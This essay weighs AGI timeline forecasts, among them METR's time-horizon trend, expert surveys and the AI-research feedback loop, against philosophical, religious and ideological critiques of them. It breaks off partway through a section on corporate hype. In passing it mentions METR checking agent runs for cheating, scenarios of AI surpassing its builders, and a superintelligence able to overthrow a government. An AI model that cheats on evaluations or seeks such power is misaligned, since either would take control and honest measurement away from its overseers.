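# Cultural and philosophical critiques of AGI forecasts, and whether they bear on the dates

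## What do AGI forecasts claim, and what do they rest on?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. People haven't agreed on a more precise definition, which matters when they predict when AGI will arrive. AI researchers, company heads and independent forecasters publish such predictions, and by late 2026 many of the predicted dates were before 2030.

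Some critics dispute the technical case for these predictions. Others, including philosophers, historians, sociologists and journalists, attribute the predictions to a secular religion, a political ideology or a sales pitch. Forecasters commonly reply that this second kind of criticism doesn't affect their technical reasons. Judging that reply requires knowing what those reasons are.

### The name

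The ambition to build a machine with human-level abilities is as old as AI research, but the term "artificial general intelligence" is recent. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and had no title they liked. "Real AI" seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. Some years later, he learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could stand in for a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation.

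According to Pei Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, the "general" in the term was inspired by the "g factor", the common ability that psychologists infer from people's tendency to do similarly well on different mental tests.

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) distinguished AGI work from ordinary AI research as "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". The new name therefore came with an expectation about timing, well before anyone had a trend line to support it.

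### What a forecast looks like

The simplest kind of forecast is a date. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, by 2030. Readers can't tell from a date alone how sure the forecaster is. Someone who names 2030 because they see even odds of superintelligence by then also sees even odds that it comes later, which readers can easily miss.

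Other forecasters give a probability for a fixed period. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year, provided nobody slows development down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A fuller forecast spreads probability over the whole range of outcomes. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra estimated the length of the longest software task, measured in hours of human work, that the best AI system would manage by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile 15 and her 80th percentile 40, which leaves a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

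Some forecasts are scenarios, of which *AI 2027* is the best known. It describes how AI systems take over AI research and then surpass the people who built them. A scenario is good for showing how one development would lead to another, but it is a poor guide to how confident its writers are, because they can think a path worth describing without thinking it more likely than not.

### Time horizons

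The most cited evidence for early dates is a chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure behind it, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task at which it fails half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task; where it has no reliable human time, it relies on an estimate. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance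 of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The fit gives *h* and *β* for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The parameter *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two and a half hours.

People often misread the result. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human needs for the task, and agents usually finish faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and succeeded on some runs but not others on the rest.

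When METR published its first results in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes. METR (2026), in a January revision of the measure, put the doubling time over 2019 to 2025 at around seven months. METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came with a much longer set of tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update found recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length now doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent with the March 2025 result, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes between five and six doublings, which happened in about twenty months.

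### Computing power, surveys and the research loop

Another kind of forecast starts from hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, it grows 256-fold in four years. To get a date from this trend, a forecaster must also estimate how much computing AGI requires. Cotra did this in a 2020 report, using estimates of how much computation a human brain performs, and then projected when somebody could afford to train a model on the scale they implied. The growth trend is well documented, but the requirement is much closer to guesswork, and the date depends just as heavily on it.

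Forecasts also come from surveys of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent to a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth distribution to each person's answers and averaged the distributions. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the average reached 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. For machines that can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, it did not reach 50% until 2116. The two targets look nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap of almost seventy years. The form of the question also mattered. Respondents who named the year for a given probability gave the all-tasks milestone a 50% chance of arriving within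 17 years, while those who named the probability for a given year gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years.

These answers date from the fall of 2023, and some are already out of date. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, but AI systems have already done so. Survey results also depend on who answers, so they may be biased, but even a perfectly representative sample would have had the wording problem.

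The last kind of evidence concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data from Anthropic, a leading AI company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizes the assessment as finding that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing research.

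The effect on the dates depends on a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026) breaks into steps in *Updates from METR report*. A more capable model supplies more research labor. This adds to the total research effort, which also includes computing for experiments, and more effort yields a more capable model. If a 10% improvement leads, after one trip around the loop, to a further 12% improvement, and later rounds grow in the same way, progress accelerates on its own, even with a fixed stock of chips. If it leads to only a 5% improvement, each round is smaller than the last and the process fades. Davidson took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress will accelerate on its own. He reasons that a shortage of computing for experiments has not stopped a twofold speed-up but could still stop a larger one.

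### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Legg, who supplied the name, also gave one of the most quoted forecasts. In November 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, on the news site Digg, reported that he put the chance at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. By Minimal AGI he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, though not necessarily as well as the best of them. His co-founder Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI slightly later and sets a higher bar. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects it in two to three years and defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has suggested an "Einstein Test", which checks whether a system trained only on what physicists knew in 1911 can derive general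 relativity.

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. His group, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, shortened its forecasts in November. Kokotajlo gave his estimate in a conversation with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. The two differ mainly over whether better AI can keep improving itself on a fixed pool of chips and data. Erdil does not think present evidence justifies much confidence that it can. He still puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about one in five.

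These four figures are not all forecasts of the same thing. Legg's agent could exist years before Erdil's full automation, so both men could be right.

### Five premises

Behind nearly all of these forecasts lie the same five assumptions:

1. The target can be specified well enough that people could tell whether AI had reached it.
2. Some measured ability has followed a trend.
3. The trend will continue.
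4. Money, chips, electric power and researchers will keep growing.
5. Success on the measure carries over to the target.

The simplest forecast from METR's chart extends its trend. The horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is fifty times as long, so the horizon would have to double between five and six times to reach it. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about twenty months. A forecaster using this method would predict that by July 2028 an AI system will complete, half the time, a project that takes a skilled person a year, and would count such a system as AGI.

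METR's data gives no reason to treat the ability to complete a year-long project as the threshold for general intelligence. A ten-year threshold would be as easy to defend, and it would move the forecast date twelve months later. If the definition of AGI includes physical work, as one covering "every occupation" must, no point on METR's chart corresponds to it, because the tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Whether any definition of AGI is precise enough to support a date is a separate dispute.

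The measured trend is fairly well supported, with some weaknesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recomputed the results while allowing for failed human attempts and for guesswork in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is tolerable for the simple forecast, because a factor of 2.3 is a little over one doubling, or about four months. It would be worse if METR's stronger human testers tended to get the harder tasks, because that would distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

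Equal gains on the scale may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, though elsewhere it rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, so some of the past trend reflects easier progress. The forecast from 40 hours upward lies outside this easier range, but the data there are thin. In the January version of the test, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

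**Continuation.** If the doubling time went back to seven months, the year-long project would arrive in early 2030 instead of July 2028. METR fits an exponential curve rather than an S-shaped one because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It also points out that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. That seems a sound reason for not estimating a ceiling from the chart, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Knowing what has driven progress gives better support for the premise that growth will continue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers: training on ever more data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), letting models compute for longer before they answer, and better software around the model. All four have kept working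 so far. But if part of the recent acceleration came from companies moving computing into reinforcement learning, that part must end once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the computing budget.

A trend in AI progress can continue only while someone funds it. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine the past decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that every input had contributed substantially, and that progress would have suffered most if computing prices had fallen half as much. If spending levels off at the end of 2027 and the doubling time lengthens to 7.2 months, the projected date for the year-long project slips to the spring of 2029. Those who expect a research loop reply that AI labor will replace scarce human researchers. It may well do so, but AI labor also needs chips and power.

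The simple forecast is weakest in assuming that performance on test tasks carries over to real jobs. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Its tasks come mostly from software, suit a newcomer with no knowledge of the project, and can be scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and can't be scored that way. The November update tested work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful, though some newer models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) at Epoch AI tested six models on the group's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the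 two top scorers on its benchmark index.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam estimates the size of the gap. Using benchmark scores, he estimates that the best models of September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times the horizon OpenAI found for tasks in its own research, which works out at about twelve minutes. METR never measured the 26.7 hours itself. Naam's critics have also objected that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI, and that some of the real-world tasks may be impossible, which would lower any 80% figure.

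If the factor of 133 were constant and held at 50% success too, closing the gap would take about seven more doublings, which would move the forecast from July 2028 to the summer of 2030. The delay would be only about two years because exponential growth makes up a constant factor quickly. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would imply. If he is right, the chart's doubling time is the wrong one to use for real work, and adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

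### Criticizing a premise and criticizing a person

In his essay, Naam takes care to criticize only the premises of the forecasts. He calls the people at METR and the AI Futures Project competent and honest, and says they did the best they could without real-world data, but argues that their charts mislead. His argument doesn't rely on what forecasters believe, whom they work for or what they hope will happen.

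On his podcast, Patel discussed a comment from a reader named Jim, who asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI every day and guessed that he did not. Jim added that he had such a job himself and that what he saw there did not match Patel's account. The first remark is about Patel, while the second is about carry-over and makes the same point that Naam makes with company data. Critics often make both kinds of remark together, and a forecaster who takes offense at the first may fail to answer the second.

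Criticism of a forecast's premises can directly change the date it supports. Criticism of the forecaster can't do this, since GPT-6 Astra's horizon is the same length whether or not Hassabis runs a company that sells AI. But few people who hear a forecast can check its premises. They rely largely on testimony, so the competence and interests of the people involved are part of their evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an extreme case, because METR states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders who shortened their timelines because of the assessment were trusting METR's judgment, and trusting Anthropic not to have hidden anything that pointed the other way. A METR researcher who has seen the unredacted data doesn't have to trust Anthropic's redactions, while a legislator who has only read about the assessment in a newspaper must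 also trust the newspaper's account.

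## Do AGI forecasts come from ideology or religion?

Some critics who trace AGI to an ideology or a faith conclude that nobody should build it, some that people believe in it for bad reasons, and a few that it is a fantasy. Most of them are not trying to correct a forecast date. Benchmark results may be a good answer to critics who call AGI a fantasy, but they don't address objections to the motives of the people building it. Those objections are also no reason to expect AGI later.

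### The TESCREAL argument

The best-known argument of this kind appears in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper in First Monday by the computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres had coined it while Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics for that site.

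Transhumanists want people to use technology to get past natural limits such as aging. Extropianism was an optimistic, mostly libertarian branch of transhumanism that flourished in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect the Singularity, a point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow, and many of them want to bring it about. Cosmists look forward to minds merging with machines and spreading through the universe. One of them is Ben Goertzel, whose book gave AGI its name. The rationalists are an online movement whose members try to reason better, often using Bayes' theorem. Effective altruists look for the charitable acts that do the most good. Longtermists give the same weight to people alive now and people in the distant future, who could be enormously numerous.

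Much of the evidence for treating these seven as one bundle concerns people and money. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* takes its list of affiliations from a table in the paper. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an MIT Technology Review article (Heaven, 2025), tells part of the same history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and the investor Peter Thiel funded it early on. Yudkowsky reportedly introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became one of its first big investors. Thiel and Elon Musk then helped set up OpenAI in 2015. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI.

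The claimed descent from eugenics begins with a word. Globaia dates "transhumanism" to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley put it into circulation, and the organized movement to the late 1980s. Huxley was also a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. With that link in place, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People from the seven movements founded, funded or inspired much of the effort to build AGI.
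2. The movements share a moral outlook, and this outlook motivates much of the effort.
3. The outlook grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and the racism, ableism and class prejudice of that tradition remain widespread among the people building AGI.
4. As a result, their systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them evade accountability.
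5. Therefore researchers should work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, and should stop trying to build a system that supposedly knows everything.

The paper's conclusion is about the worth of AGI. Even if every line is true, AGI could still arrive in 2028, because a rich movement with bad motives may well succeed. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper, Gebru's research institute DAIR does mock the timing, portraying chief executives as promising utopia "any day now" for seven trillion dollars. But the paper's argument doesn't depend on this mockery.

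The fifth line does not depend on the third either. Engineers cannot test a system meant for everything against a specific job, as they can a medical scanner. This is an ordinary engineering argument, which readers can judge without knowing about Huxley. It also bears more directly on the forecasts than the history of eugenics does, because people who cannot specify what a system is for may have equal trouble recognizing when it has arrived.

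### Is there a bundle?

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who want a left-wing futurism, reject the TESCREAL bundle. They think the critics have imagined a cabal of Silicon Valley elites behind a set of complicated and quite different philosophies. They compare this to conspiracy thinking and call the label an excuse for lazy scholarship. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan similarly asks whether the label is informative.

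The movements do overlap in membership. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom would each fit most of the seven labels, and people can know one another and fund one another's projects without conspiring. A shared moral outlook is harder to establish. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, recalls that effective altruists began by arguing that donors should care about faraway people as much as about those close to home, and that cheap mosquito nets might save more lives than flashier projects. Nothing in those arguments suggests roots in eugenics. But Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence, so the connection Gebru and Torres draw has some basis. It is probably strong for some of the seven movements and weak for others. Globaia sensibly cautions that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they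 are to these ideologies.

People in the bundle also want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants an international ban on AGI development, enforced up to the point of nuclear retaliation. Accelerationists want to build AGI as fast as possible. Torres responds on the DAIR page that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true of the distant future they imagine, but their disagreement matters to a legislator choosing between a ban and a subsidy.

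People who dread AGI and people who long for it both tend to expect it soon, so wishful thinking cannot be the whole explanation for forecasts of early dates. A critic can reply that both camps read the same books and websites. That is a better explanation, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, because people who had all learned something true would also be expected to share sources.

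*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics. It traces their language about millenarianism to theological and ideological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century over determinism and postmillennialism, the Christian doctrine that Christ will return after a long era of progress. If this history is correct, and if theological ancestry discredits a view, then it discredits Torres's criticism along with the forecasts. Inferring that a belief is false merely from how people came to hold it is the genetic fallacy. Gebru and Torres don't need to commit it, because they can reach their conclusion without claiming that any forecast is false.

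### AGI as apocalypse

Torres's Truthdig article *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* separates descriptive claims, about how things are or will be, from normative claims, about how they ought to be. Torres argues that Silicon Valley has a descriptive eschatology, a set of beliefs about how history will end. A forecast is also a descriptive claim, so the religious version of the charge bears more directly on the dates than the argument about eugenics does.

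The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has made the most detailed case for a religious origin. Geraci and Robinson recount his argument that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their popular books from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts, such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. Geraci calls the result "Apocalyptic AI". In the ancient texts, good and evil divide the universe, God is about to replace it with a new world, and the faithful will enter that world in purified bodies. In the modern books, minds are trapped in decaying bodies, intelligent machines are about to transform the world, and people will enter the new world by "uploading" themselves into computers.

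In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci claims that these beliefs result from apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. This is a stronger claim than resemblance, which could be coincidence. As support, he notes that other approaches to robotics and AI are common in Japan. He also finds the beliefs in Rolling Stone, engineering magazines and US government reports, and argues that the beliefs' credibility made it possible to found Singularity University in California.

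Geraci's conclusion is about where a belief comes from and why it is popular, and the comparison with Japan gives it some support. But it best explains which hopes people attach to intelligent machines, and a culture could shape those hopes without being the reason anyone expects the machines. Uploading is central to Apocalyptic AI, yet a forecaster who extends METR's chart does not need it. Forecasters share only the word "soon" with the apocalypses. Believers have often expected the end within their own lifetimes, which is a good reason to examine how a forecaster arrived at "soon", but the history of religion gives no alternative date.

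The Social Science Research Council has published a longer comparison of AI predictions with the stages of earlier prophecies. In the final stage, a perfect new era follows a crisis. The comparison's earliest case is Simon bar Giora, a leader of the first-century Jewish revolt against Rome. His victories made some people think he might bring the Messianic Age, but the Romans captured and executed him.

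True predictions can also fit the pattern. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that physicists might soon be able to make extremely powerful bombs from uranium. A small group of initiates was announcing an imminent and terrible power that most people had never heard of, and within six years the bombs existed. A reader who knew only the shape of the story could not have told Einstein's warning from the hopes about bar Giora. The difference was that Einstein's warning rested on fission experiments that other physicists could repeat.

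Some forecasts come with no argument to examine. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn (2026) describes hearing Musk predict that money won't matter in 2036. Kahn first took this for an economic forecast by a well-informed man. On reflection, he saw no particular reason to think that AI would abolish money by then, and decided that Musk was preaching. The prediction is undermined by the missing reason, while the religious reading only explains why Musk would make it. If Musk had given a good argument for 2036, the argument would have been just as good even if he was preaching.

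### Is the belief held on faith?

A different religious charge ignores the content of the belief and looks at its grounds. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, borrow a framework from the philosophy of religion. They call a proposition "weighty-and-unseen" if it entails some momentous being or event that nobody has yet observed. The existence of God is the traditional kind of case, and the arrival of the Singularity within a century is theirs. Their argument can be put like this:

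1. A person may believe a weighty-and-unseen proposition on one of three bases: deductive argument (rationalism, in the philosophers' sense), direct perception (empiricism), or faith in the absence of evidence or even against it (fideism).
2. The abstract arguments that the Singularity is coming all fail.
3. Perceived facts count against it, since a sharp toddler "makes a mockery of" any machine that tries to converse.
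4. Therefore people who believe in the Singularity are fideists.
5. Fideism may be acceptable in religion, but it isn't in science and engineering.

This conclusion is about believers in the Singularity. A longer version, with Paul Bello as a third author, appeared the next year in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. In it, the three say outright that they are not denying that the Singularity will come. They argue that people who believe in it now do so on faith, whatever the future holds.

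The third premise has not lasted. Chatbots now hold conversations on almost any subject, at a level that no toddler and few adults could match. If the toddler was evidence against the Singularity in 2011, then losing the toddler ought to count for something in its favor. (How much is another matter, since fluent conversation is a long way from machines that improve themselves without limit.)

The weakest premise is the first, because it leaves out induction. Seismologists may give a fault an even chance of causing a major earthquake within thirty years. That earthquake is weighty and unseen, and they can neither deduce nor perceive it, but they do not take it on faith. They estimate its probability from past earthquakes and measured strain. AI forecasters had an argument of the same form when the Bringsjords were writing. In their introduction to the volume, Eden and colleagues describe the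 "Argument from Acceleration", which holds that technological progress has long been accelerating, that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for decades, and that a radical transformation is therefore likely. The argument may be bad, but to show that it is, a critic would have to examine the history of technology and the reasons for expecting the trend to continue.

Even a moderate rationalist, in the Bringsjords' framework, needs one "evident" argument for a conclusion, though not a proof. This is a standard for outright belief, and a forecaster who gives AGI a 65% chance doesn't claim that its arrival is evident. Their attack on the abstract arguments has the same problem. In the longer version, they point out that human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer, in which case AI could never equal them. They conclude that human-level AI is not certain, which few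 forecasters would dispute. In a reply printed with the chapter, the writer Michael Anissimov objected that there is little reason to think human minds have such powers.

Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularized the Singularity, also replied in the volume. He granted that claims about future technology can rarely be proved or tested decisively, and proposed considering several scenarios and watching for symptoms and benchmarks that would favor one over another. METR and the AI Futures Project now do something fairly similar. Vinge conceded that some of the players might be "somewhat fideistic" but did not think this was bad in entrepreneurs. His method suggests that the charge of fideism does apply to anyone who is sure of a date and cannot name a measurement that would change their mind.

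### What believers do with the belief

The essays of 2026 mostly discuss the consequences of the belief rather than its grounds. Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, an essay in TIME, uses "eschatology" more broadly than Torres does, to mean anyone's picture of the ultimate future, including political optimism. In this sense, New York's socialist mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has an eschatology in which people build a better future with free buses and childcare. Stephen Miller, an architect of the Trump administration's immigration policy, has one in which they recover a better past by closing the border. Bucar argues that what people believe is coming determines what they feel obligated to do now, and that technology leaders' beliefs are therefore shaping AI behind closed doors.

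That is a persuasive argument about ethics and power. But on Bucar's definition, the skeptics have an eschatology too, and so does a person who expects the next fifty years to be much like the last fifty. If everyone has one, having one can't distinguish unreliable forecasters from reliable ones.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, is more alarmed. She begins with SpaceX's sale of shares in June, which briefly made Musk the first trillionaire. The company's pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that the AI industry is about to create AGI or superintelligence. She sees an "AI cult" behind such claims that wants to automate away human labor and agency and to replace democracy with rule by oligarchs. She had long thought the ideas too strange to be worth debating, but changed her mind in 2025 because their believers had gained power and were using it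 to dismantle the institutions that protect everyone else.

Maréchal is concerned about the damage that people convinced AGI is near can do. They can do it whether or not they are right, and an accurate forecast would presumably make them more dangerous, so citing benchmarks would not answer her criticism. But this danger is not evidence about when AGI will come. When she does describe AGI, she describes a class of sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings. Shane Legg's Minimal AGI is far more modest, so doubts about omniscient machines do not apply to his forecast.

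The religious charge comes from more than one political camp. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), published in a conservative Catholic magazine, uses Gebru and Torres's acronym and calls the movement "an ape of Catholicism". Sammons and Maréchal would presumably disagree about a great deal, but both object to the kind of future these believers want, an objection that again concerns the worth of AGI.

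Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) goes further, arguing that the believers are wrong about the world as well as about values. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed* reports that he finds their vision of an ever-growing society in space, with AI freeing people from their biological limits, "implausible and morally fraught". Becker considers warnings of doom part of this vision too, and Religion News Service reports that he finds the same fantasy of technological salvation in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His argument is partly about what is possible, but it casts doubt on immortality and life among the stars. An AI system that did every office job would count as AGI under most definitions, even though it would bring neither.

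In his review, Farrell, a political scientist, notes that the book treats AI as a myth and not as a working technology. He compares the believers to the alchemists whom the emperor Rudolf II paid to look for the Philosopher's Stone, though both he and Becker deny that these visions are inherently stupid. Farrell also draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove them to work and save, and that their savings helped to create modern capitalism. Farrell suggests that the quest for eternal life may similarly have led people to build models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative and expensive. If he is right, a belief with religious roots helped to produce a technology that works.

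Farrell's more troubling observation is that Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky worked out their ideas in the 1990s and 2000s, long before large language models existed, and that their community then came to dominate the debate about what the models could become. People who already expect an intelligence explosion may well see the start of one in ambiguous data. That is a reason to prefer evidence whose results the believers could not control, such as measured time horizons, but not to ignore such evidence when it agrees with them.

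In June 2025, Farrell doubted that current approaches would lead to self-improving AGI anytime soon, and reported that most members of a leading association of AI researchers shared the doubt. This view about dates rested on technical judgment, his own and other people's, so technical findings can change it, and METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence against it. The history of the alchemists has no bearing on it. By the time he republished the review in October 2026 as *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell 2026), its history had held up better than its forecast.

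### The comparison with conspiracy theories

Heaven, a journalist who has covered AI for more than a decade, compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He says AGI has just about all of the three features such theories need: enough flexibility for belief to survive when things don't go as planned, a promise of a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering hidden truths, and an offer of salvation from the horrors of this world.

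He almost immediately concedes that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy and that the analogy is imperfect. He also says he does not mean to dismiss the "often jaw-dropping" results that people in the field, including believers, have achieved. So it would be unfair to answer him by pointing out that the results are real.

Of the three features, only flexibility has much to do with evidence. Hidden truths and salvation help to explain why an idea attracts people, but researchers working on a cancer vaccine are also looking for a hidden truth that would save people from a horror. If no observation could count against AGI, however, its believers' confidence would be worth nothing as evidence. Heaven takes an example of such a belief from Jeremy Cohen, who studied a community in Arizona whose members thought they were immortal. When members died, the others concluded that the dead must have done something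 wrong and treated each death as a suicide.

Heaven argues that AGI is like this because deadlines come and go "with a shrug" and believers adjust their timelines. He cites OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, which disappointed many enthusiasts. They moved their predictions later rather than concluding that language models would never lead to AGI.

But a reasonable forecaster would also move a prediction later after a disappointing result. The community in Arizona, by contrast, did not lower its estimate of how long its members would live. One weak model is modest evidence against an early date and weaker evidence against AGI ever arriving, so a delay of a year or two could be about right. If forecasters only ever postponed, that would be stronger evidence that they were protecting a belief, but the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in November 2026. One summer is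 too short a record to show whether forecasters revise by the right amount.

Heaven's other checkable claim is that nobody knows how to build AGI. This is true in the sense that nobody has published a recipe and shown that it works, but forecasts from trends don't require a recipe. In March 2025 nobody could have written down exactly how to build an AI system with the time horizons of late 2026, and companies built such systems anyway. Still, the claim gives some reason to doubt that the trend will continue. Engineers with a complete design can say what remains to be done, whereas people extending a curve must hope that reaching AGI doesn't depend on a missing idea. That should make them less sure of an early date, but it doesn't imply that the date is far off.

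The philosopher Shannon Vallor goes further in the article, saying there is no real evidence that AGI is around the corner. METR had published its first chart seven months earlier. Vallor could reasonably deny that a chart of software tasks is evidence about general intelligence, but then she would be disputing whether performance on those tasks tracks general intelligence, and the comparison with conspiracy theories would play no part in her argument.

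Heaven suggested to David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, that AGI sounded like an article of faith. Krueger called this "completely backwards" because he thinks the article of faith is that AGI won't happen. He expected AGI in perhaps five years, though he granted that nobody knows for sure, and said he saw no obvious reason why it would not come. Goertzel similarly told Heaven that he doesn't think language models will become human-level AGI, but that nobody can prove they won't. These remarks count against the claim that AGI is impossible, but they don't support a forecast of five years over one of fifty.

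In much of his conclusion, Heaven objects that the pursuit of AGI draws money and talent away from more immediate uses of technology, and he cites a partnership of up to $100 billion between OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. He also suspects that the myth serves the companies' commercial interests. Unlike the objections of Gebru and Torres or of Maréchal, his complaint about waste depends on the forecast. If AGI is decades away or unattainable, the money might have done far more good in ordinary health care. If it is three years away and can do medical research, the same spending could be a bargain, at least for someone who thinks that AGI would be safe and that its owners would share the benefits. Evidence about the trend is therefore relevant to this complaint.

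## Are AGI forecasts hype that serves the companies?

Heaven's suspicion that belief in AGI serves the companies' commercial interests requires no ideology or faith, only a motive. Critics who develop the suspicion usually argue along these lines:

1. A company that convinces people AGI is near attracts investment, talented staff and lenient regulation.
2. It gets these benefits as long as people believe it, whether or not AGI really is near.
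3. The company would therefore predict AGI soon in either case.
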